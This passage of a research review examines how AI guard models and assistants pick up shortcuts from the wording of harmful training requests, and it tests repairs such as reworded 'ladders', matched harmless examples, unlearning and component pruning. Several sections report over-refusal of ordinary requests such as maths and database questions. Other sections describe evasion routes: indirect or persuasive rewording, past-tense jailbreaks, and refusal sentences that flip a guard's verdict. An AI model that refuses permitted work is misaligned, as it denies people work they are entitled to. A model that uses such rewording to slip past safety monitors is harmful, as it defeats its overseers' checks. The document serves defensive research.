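None of these experiments varied who wrote the harmful requests. A direct test of whether machine authorship causes the shortcut would train the same model twice, once on model-written harmful requests and once on human-written ones matched in topic, number and balance. It would then test both copies on requests that people sent for their own reasons. No published experiment appears to have done this for assistants or guard models, so the fourth claim has no direct evidence. The existing experiments cover related tasks or remove whole sources of data at once.

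#### Toxic sentences and hate speech

The closest match in design comes from detoxification, the task of rewriting a rude sentence politely. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained the same small model, BART, on different versions of a dataset of paired toxic and neutral sentences. People wrote the toxic sentences in one version, and language models generated them from neutral text in the others. BART's joint score for politeness, meaning and fluency was 0.481 with the human data. It was 0.428 to 0.459 when the language models rewrote neutral sentences from the same collection, and 0.322 to 0.362 when they rewrote negative reviews from another collection.

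All the synthetic versions did worse than the human version, but the human version had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test sentences. The losses were larger for the reviews, where both the source text and the writer changed.

Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary of insults. The human data contained 390 different insults and the synthetic sets 293 to 386, but their results don't closely track that count. Llama 3 72B used the fewest different insults of any generator but produced better training data than Llama 3 8B, which used 342. Qwen3 32B used 386 on the reviews, almost as many as people did, and its data led to a score of 0.338. Heavy repetition of a few words may matter more. One expletive appears 15,413 times in a Qwen3 set, compared with 6,080 for the most common term in the human data. Some of that repetition comes from the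 instructions, which asked the models to add profanity if possible.

In one study, by contrast, training on synthetic text improved a model's detection of hate speech on outside benchmarks. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models write short monologues in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, more than half of them based on posts from an extremist forum. Six automatic judges labelled the texts, and the researchers kept a balanced set of 67,452. DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier trained on this set, reached an average F1 of 77.5 on four outside benchmarks, three of them built from posts that people had written. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the same set raised its average from 70.7 to 78.4.

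A detector trained on synthetic text can do reasonably well on human text. This may be partly because the same eight models wrote both the hateful and the harmless examples in Zhang and colleagues' data, from the same instructions, so the detector could not use signs of machine writing to tell them apart. In the JPMorgan guard data, the harmful half was synthetic and the harmless half was real, so a detector could use those signs. But PersonaHate does not include a human-written training set of the same size and balance, so it does not show whether human-written data would have worked better. Hate speech also differs from harmful requests because the offence is in the words themselves.

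#### Removing one source at a time

Guard developers often retrain their model without one part of the data to see what that part contributes. Han and colleagues did this for WildGuard, *ExpGuard* (2026) for a guard aimed at specialised subjects, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) for a guard tested on a benchmark for the gaming platform Roblox.

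| Guard | Data removed | Test | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Real chat messages | ToxicChat (real chat messages) | −10.3 |
| ExpGuard | Real-world messages | Public benchmarks | −1.6 |
| ExpGuard | Human-written examples | Public benchmarks | −4.4 |
| Roblox guard | Synthetic examples | Its own benchmark | −59.3 |
| Roblox guard | Synthetic examples | OpenAI's moderation benchmark | −21.1 |

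The first three rows could support the view that synthetic data was the problem, but the last two could support the opposite. The largest losses came on tests that resembled the data left out of training. WildGuard lost most on real chat when it had seen no real chat, and the Roblox guard lost most on a benchmark for the detailed policies that its missing synthetic examples covered. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' results for RoBERTa classifiers on ToxicChat, where the kind of text mattered more than who had written it.

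Removing a source also removes subjects and changes the dataset's size and balance, so none of these figures isolates the effect of who wrote the examples. They measure what a source adds to the others, but testing the effect of authorship requires replacing one writer's examples with another's. Han and colleagues found that removing either the examples written by hired annotators or the synthetic adversarial prompts lowered scores, which suggests that the sources complement each other.

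#### Replacing the writer and nothing else

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of changing the writer. It had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and kept the 184 rewrites that an automatic filter still flagged. It found no significant difference between the originals and the rewrites in its tests. The rewrites kept the meaning of real posts, whereas synthetic prompts usually start from a list of harms and an instruction to be explicit. The result suggests that the source of an idea may matter more than who phrases it, but 184 pairs could miss a modest difference, and the study didn't train models on either set.

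A proper experiment would train four copies of one model, two on human-written harmful requests and two on model-written ones. Within each pair, explicitness would correlate with harm in one dataset but not in the other. If careless dataset design is the problem, both copies trained on the correlated data should fail on indirect requests, whoever wrote the data. If machine authorship has an effect of its own, the copies trained on model-written requests should do worse than those trained on human-written ones, even when explicitness is balanced.

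The comparison would also have to control for other differences between writers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared training responses written by people and by several models on ordinary tasks, and the models' responses were about three times as long and less varied in vocabulary. If the two sets of harmful requests differed that much in length, length alone could produce a gap between the copies, so researchers would have to match the lengths or measure their effect separately.

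The human-written half is also hard to collect, because test requests written by hand and requests that classifiers pick out of logs both tend to be blunt. Requests from either source could be about as explicit as the synthetic ones, and the experiment would then show little difference between people and models even if people who want harmful help usually write quite differently.

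## Training changes that weaken the shortcut

A style of wording becomes a cue when it appears mostly under one label, so the obvious repair is to write examples in that style for the other label too. The invented training set of 1,000 requests shows why this should help. A rule that read only bluntness classified 95% of that set correctly. Suppose the developer now writes every request both ways:

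| | Blunt | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 500 | 500 |

The bluntness rule now gets 1,000 of the 2,000 examples right, or 50%, so training no longer rewards it. A model that predicted labels from bluntness with 95% confidence had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.20 on the old set. Its loss on the new set is 1.52, more than twice the 0.69 of a model that gives each label 50% probability.

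The arithmetic covers only the style that the developer thought to balance. For example, words for crimes may still appear only in the harmful requests, and a guard can learn to rely on those words instead.

### Retraining a guard on the wording ladder

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tests this repair on Qwen3Guard. Karne split the 647 requests of the wording ladder into 450 for training and 197 for testing, keeping all three versions of each request in the same set. Karne retrained each copy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, then reset its cutoff to the 1% false-positive rate used in the earlier tests.

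The main measure is recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. Karne also counted false positives on 2,000 indirectly worded harmless chat messages and on XSTest's 250 harmless questions, and averaged recall over 24 outside sets of harmful prompts. The figures are means of three training runs.

| Training data | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Indirect harmless messages flagged | XSTest questions flagged | Recall on outside sets |
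|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary messages | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful ladders, ordinary messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless ladders | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 1.6% or 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
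| Harmful and harmless ladders, ladders with alarming words, distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

(Karne gives both figures for the sixth row.)

Training on the harmful requests in their original wording helped little. Nearly all of them were direct or blunt, so the guard had few indirect ones to learn from. The harmless messages contained almost none of the alarming words in the harmful ones, so the guard also learned to use those words as a cue and began to flag harmless XSTest questions.

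Training on the harmful ladders raised recall to 98%. However, ordinary chat messages rarely use the ladders' indirect wording, so indirect text in the training data was almost always labeled "unsafe". The guard flagged 16.1% of harmless messages when they were reworded indirectly, compared with 0.7% of the same messages as users had typed them.

Karne concludes that the guard had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. A guard that had learned to flag model-written prose would make the same errors, because Claude wrote two of the three versions of every harmful request, people wrote the harmless training messages, and a model wrote the indirect versions of the harmless test messages. Measuring how often the guard flagged harmless messages that a model had rewritten bluntly would help separate the two explanations.

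#### Why the harmless side needs its own ladder

Karne next had 450 ordinary chat messages rewritten at the same three levels, so that the examples under both labels had the same styles and came from the same rewriter. False positives on indirect messages fell to 1.1%, while recall stayed at 89%.

Recall on the outside sets fell from 64% to 55%, and on the prompts that use persuasion it fell from 58% to 36%. All 24 sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that treats roundabout wording as harmful scores well on them. Part of the earlier 64% probably came from relying on such wording. The average also depends heavily on SORRY-Bench, because 21 of the 24 sets are reworded, translated or enciphered versions of it.

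#### How hard negatives made the guard worse

Karne then tried the usual remedy for over-refusal, adding 1,350 harmless OR-Bench prompts to the requests in original wording. Recall fell to 4%, and the guard caught none of the persuasion prompts. OR-Bench prompts are labeled "safe", but they are indirect and close to harmful subjects. Persuasion attacks and many jailbreaks use the same style, so the guard learned to discount it.

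In the invented counts, the original set has 25 harmful and 475 harmless indirect requests, so indirect wording is a 95% reliable sign of harmlessness. Adding another 475 harmless indirect requests raises that to 97%. Hard negatives help only where harmless examples are scarce, and OR-Bench adds them where they were already plentiful.

With ladders on both sides, recall on the held-out ladder requests stayed at 91%, because the training data still contained indirect harmful requests of that kind. But recall on the outside sets fell back to 44%, the same as for the untouched guard, and recall on persuasion prompts fell from 36% to 4%. A developer who tested only on held-out ladders would have missed these drops. The benefit was a drop of about one point in the false positive rate on XSTest.

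#### Matched negatives and distillation

Fine-tuning on harmful text also made the guard more likely to flag messages with alarming words, and the harmless ladders did not correct this because their messages rarely contain such words. Karne therefore wrote another harmless ladder from 450 safe requests that do contain them. Replacing the ordinary harmless ladder with this one cut the false positive rate on XSTest to 0.3%. But the guard now gave some ordinary chat messages scores close to 1, so the cutoff had to be raised to 0.9995, and recall fell to 40%. Using both harmless ladders restored recall to 90%, with an XSTest false positive rate of 6.8%.

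The last version in the table adds distillation, which here means a penalty for changing the untouched guard's verdicts on harmless examples. For each harmless example, the loss becomes

−log p(y) + w · Σ s_k (log s_k − log t_k)

where p(y) is the probability of the correct label, s_k and t_k are the probabilities that the retrained and untouched guards give to verdict k, and w is a weight. The sum is zero when the two guards agree. Suppose the untouched guard gave a harmless message a 99% chance of being safe and the retrained one gives it 60%. The ordinary penalty is 0.51, and with w = 1 the extra term adds about 1.18. Training therefore pushes much harder against the change.

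The XSTest rate fell to 4.8%, though the 95% intervals with and without distillation overlap. Changing the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 10 made little difference. Recall on persuasion prompts was 13 points lower than with the guard that had plain ladders on both sides, so a developer has to choose between fewer false alarms and better protection against persuasion.

#### How far the result reaches

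Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern, with larger side effects. Training on harmful ladders alone raised recall from 5% to 99%, but the guard flagged 38% of indirect harmless messages. Training on both harmful and harmless ladders reduced that to 1.3%, with recall at about 90%. The guard still flagged 30% of XSTest questions, and the version with distillation flagged 13%.

Part of the improvement on outside prompts does not require retraining. When the original Qwen3Guard is allowed to flag 2% of ordinary messages instead of 1%, its recall on the outside sets rises to 53%, close to the distilled version's 52%. It then flags only 1.6% of XSTest questions. But it still catches only 45% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, while the distilled version catches 88%. The ladders therefore help most with the kind of request they contain. Karne did not retrain an assistant on them.

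### Matching examples to a known cue

Assistants can also learn the opposite association, between a style and answering. For example, fine-tuning a model on harmless requests for lists makes it more willing to answer harmful requests for lists. To fix this, Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, which adds 50 harmful requests with safe responses to 10,000 harmless training instructions and rewrites those 50 in the style of the instructions. The list style then appears with refusals as well as with answers.

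The table shows the change in the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points, after fine-tuning and testing on the same style. The middle column gives results with safety examples in their original, varied wording.

| Model and style | No safety examples | Varied wording | Matched style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, list | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
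| Llama-3.1-8B, legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, legal document | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, poem | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Fifty examples are only 0.5% of the data, far from the even split in the invented table. These models already knew how to refuse, so the examples probably only had to keep them from unlearning it, which should take much less data than teaching a new distinction.

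The advantage of matching shrinks when the training data is already varied. On Dolly, a human-written instruction set, fine-tuning without safety examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers by 41.6 points. With safety examples in varied wording, the rate ended 3.7 points below its starting level, and with matched examples it ended 4.5 points below.

SafeStyle did better than five other defences in almost every test. The next best was a method that limits how much training can change the first words of a response. It kept Qwen's rate of harmful answers within about three points of its starting level, but the model learned much less of the requested style. In legal writing, the model's win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose by 11.5 points with this method, compared with 29.7 with SafeStyle.

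SafeStyle also sometimes reduced gains in quality. Qwen's win rate in Shakespearean English rose by 12.2 points without safety examples, but by only 6.5 with SafeStyle. The main results do not include refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, so they cannot show whether the extra safety examples increased over-refusal.

#### Harmless data built from the harmful data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* trains the model to answer harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests. This small set of rewrites reduced refusals of ordinary chat requests far more than a much larger generic set did.

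The effect was even larger on technical tasks. The Llama 3 model's refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% with the generic set to 1.0% with the matched one, and its refusals of database questions fell from 99.1% to 5.4%. Words such as "drop" and "execute" may have been easier to separate from harm because they are routine in database work.

The study says that its method reduces refusals to below the level before safety training, but in its own results for this model, refusals rose from 5% to 21.1% on the chat requests and from 10% to 56% on JailbreakBench's harmless requests. Training on the generic set raised refusals of the JailbreakBench requests to 96%, so the matched set was still a large improvement.

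Matching also made the model easier to attack. After training on supervised examples, the model did not refuse 1.4% of SORRY-Bench requests with the generic set and 8.0% with the matched one. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 8.2% and 25.3%. The study counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of these replies may have been harmless.

#### Generating both halves together

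Developers can also match risky and harmless requests when they generate the data. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, each of 74 open models writes pairs of risky and harmless requests that share surface features. Since the same model writes both requests, its writing habits should not reveal the label. The SingGuard Team also removes near-duplicates separately among risky and harmless requests, so that a harmless request can stay in the data with its nearly identical risky partner.

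The training data for malicious code has 147,935 risky requests but only 46,562 of the harmless requests paired with them, possibly because the filters discard a harmless example when a second model labels it risky. The discarded examples are likely to be the ones most similar to their risky counterparts, which would be the most useful for breaking a shortcut.

The resulting guards reach an F1 score of at least 94% on the team's own benchmarks, which come from a similar pipeline. The largest reaches 91.3% on prompts adapted from five public datasets. The reported experiments include no guard trained without the pairing, so it is unclear how much the pairing helped. Both prompts in a pair also share the risky request's style, and if the generators write mostly blunt risky requests, indirect harmful ones remain rare.

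Aegis 2.0's varied safe responses only weaken the refusal cue for guards that check responses. Adding training responses that refuse and then comply, labeled "harmful", would address the cue more directly. *When Refusal Looks Safe* does not test this because it repairs guards that are already trained.

### Changing what the model learns from each example

#### Unlearning in place of refusals

If a model can learn to link a label to a surface cue, a developer might train it without refusals. Chen and colleagues tried this with machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose a capability instead of teaching it a new response. They applied it to the image-and-text model that had learned to refuse queries beginning with "share" and answer those beginning with "what".

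One of their two methods, RMU, takes the model's internal activations M(x) for an unsafe example x and reduces

‖M(x) − c · v‖²

where v is a fixed random vector and c sets its size. Training pushes the activations towards a meaningless point, so the model can no longer build a useful answer from them. The other method, NPO, lowers the probability of the unwanted text relative to the original model. Both also train on safe examples to protect ordinary abilities.

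| | Refusal training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe queries answered, original wording | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe queries answered, opening with "what" | 55.0% | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| Safe queries refused, opening with "share" | 91.8% | 11.7% | 7.6% |

Unlearning made both cues much weaker, and accuracy on four general question-answering tests fell by up to about two points. After RMU the model was safer, but it refused only 4.8% of the unsafe queries and gave irrelevant replies to 94%. A person who asks about self-harm would get an unrelated answer instead of an explanation or a referral.

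This also affects the last row of the table, which counts refusals. An RMU model that reacted wrongly to "share" would probably produce irrelevant text instead. Chen and colleagues show a correct reply to one harmless query of this kind but do not report how often the replies were irrelevant. The unsafe and safe training examples still differ in their opening words, so the model could have learned to scramble its answers when a prompt contains "share". The 7.6% may therefore understate how often the cue still misleads the model.

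#### Switching off part of a guard

Feng and colleagues repair already trained guards that treat a refusal phrase as proof of safety. Without changing the guard's weights, they attach an on/off switch to each neuron and each attention head (a part that carries information between tokens). Training sorts these components into one group that must reproduce the guard's correct verdicts and another that must reproduce its mistakes on 300 examples in which an added refusal flipped the verdict. A penalty keeps the second group small, and the researchers then switch that group off permanently.

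Across seven guards, the average share of harmful responses whose verdict flipped when a refusal was added fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on the WildGuard test set. For WildGuard, the share fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The repair turned off 8.6% of WildGuard's components and between 0.7% and 4.3% of the other guards' components. It also worked when the refusal appeared in the middle or at the end of a response, although the training examples had it only at the start. The tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they are weaker evidence that it works for other wordings.

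The average F1 score on unmodified responses fell by only 0.3 points, but recall rose by about five points, so precision must have fallen. Based on the published scores, Llama Guard 3 1B's recall rose from 64% to 77% while its precision fell from about 70% to 56%, and WildGuard's precision fell from about 87% to 81%. A guard that flags more responses is harder to flip, so some of the improvement may come from a general shift towards "harmful". GuardReasoner 1B kept the highest flip rate, at 11.7%.

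#### Training a classifier to keep reading its instructions

The classifier that Martin and Roger trained on cyber harm did not follow new instructions and continued to classify for harm. They largely corrected this by training it afterwards on 200,000 ordinary instructions, which slightly reduced its accuracy on the original task.

Order mattered because a classification example trains the model on a single token, the verdict, while an average instruction example has about 4,000. The mixture had 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million instruction tokens, so shuffling the two together left the classification training with too little influence. Training on classification first, or giving its examples more weight, worked better. The same model also wrote the instruction responses, so that the second stage would not teach it a new writing style.

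This repair stops a classifier from inferring its task from the data, but the experiments did not test whether it also weakens a cue such as bluntness. A classifier that reads its instructions correctly could still use an input's wording to decide whether those instructions apply.

### Reasoning over written rules

Training on stock refusals teaches a model which requests to refuse but not why. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, also teaches it the reasons. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, reasons about how they apply, and answers. OpenAI then trains a model on the reasoning and the answer without showing it the rules, so that it has to recall them. A judge model that can see the rules then scores the answers during reinforcement learning.

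Training a model on text that discusses what the user wants and which rule covers it could weaken the shortcut, because the model cannot reproduce that discussion from the request's bluntness alone. But if every harmful request in the training data is still blunt, the model may not learn to recognise an aim that the user only implies.

OpenAI reports that its o-series reasoning models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests. A fall in only one kind of error could come from a shift towards caution or leniency, so a fall in both is better evidence. OpenAI measured both errors on tests including StrongREJECT and XSTest. Almost all the StrongREJECT requests in Karne's ladder were direct or blunt as written, and neither test measures how a model responds as the same request becomes less explicit.

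The closest evidence on mild wording is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, in which o1-preview, an early o-series model, still answered many of the reworded requests. Where it noticed the danger but answered because the question was about history, it applied the wrong exception, an error that understanding the request better would not fix. The result is from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

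Later work has mostly used the method for purposes other than recognising harmful requests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, used it to train models not to act covertly. Some guards now use reasoning too. In Karne's tests, the reasoning guard gpt-oss-safeguard was the least sensitive to wording but still missed many of the softened requests that Gemma answered. Karne also cites a 2026 guard, Reflect-guard, whose training on written-out reasoning raised its recall on adversarial prompts.

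A guard's reasoning can also pick up a cue from its training labels, as GuardReasoner's probably did. Martin and Roger found that training Qwen3-8B only on one-token verdicts about cyber harm improved the verdicts it gave after reasoning, raising AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94. Training on labels alone can therefore change the conclusions a model reaches by reasoning, and a shortcut might carry over too.

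A direct test would be to train two copies of an assistant on the same requests, one with stock refusals and one with reasoning over rules, and evaluate both on a wording ladder. No published study appears to have done this.

### Models write most of the repairs

Language models produced most of the text in these repairs. Claude wrote the ladders, GPT-4o restyled SafeStyle's examples and removed the harm from the refusal-trigger data, Gemma wrote Aegis 2.0's extra responses, and 74 models wrote SingGuard-NSFA's pairs. A repaired model that does well on text from the same generator may have learned only how that generator writes indirect requests. Karne's outside sets are a partial check, and recall rose much less on them than on the held-out ladders.

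Models also refuse to write some requests. Claude's refusals left Karne's ladders with little on biology, so training on them may not weaken the shortcut for the requests where a miss could do the most damage. A developer could fill the gap with human writers or a less restricted model, but the same source would also have to write harmless biology requests, or its style would become a new cue for harm.
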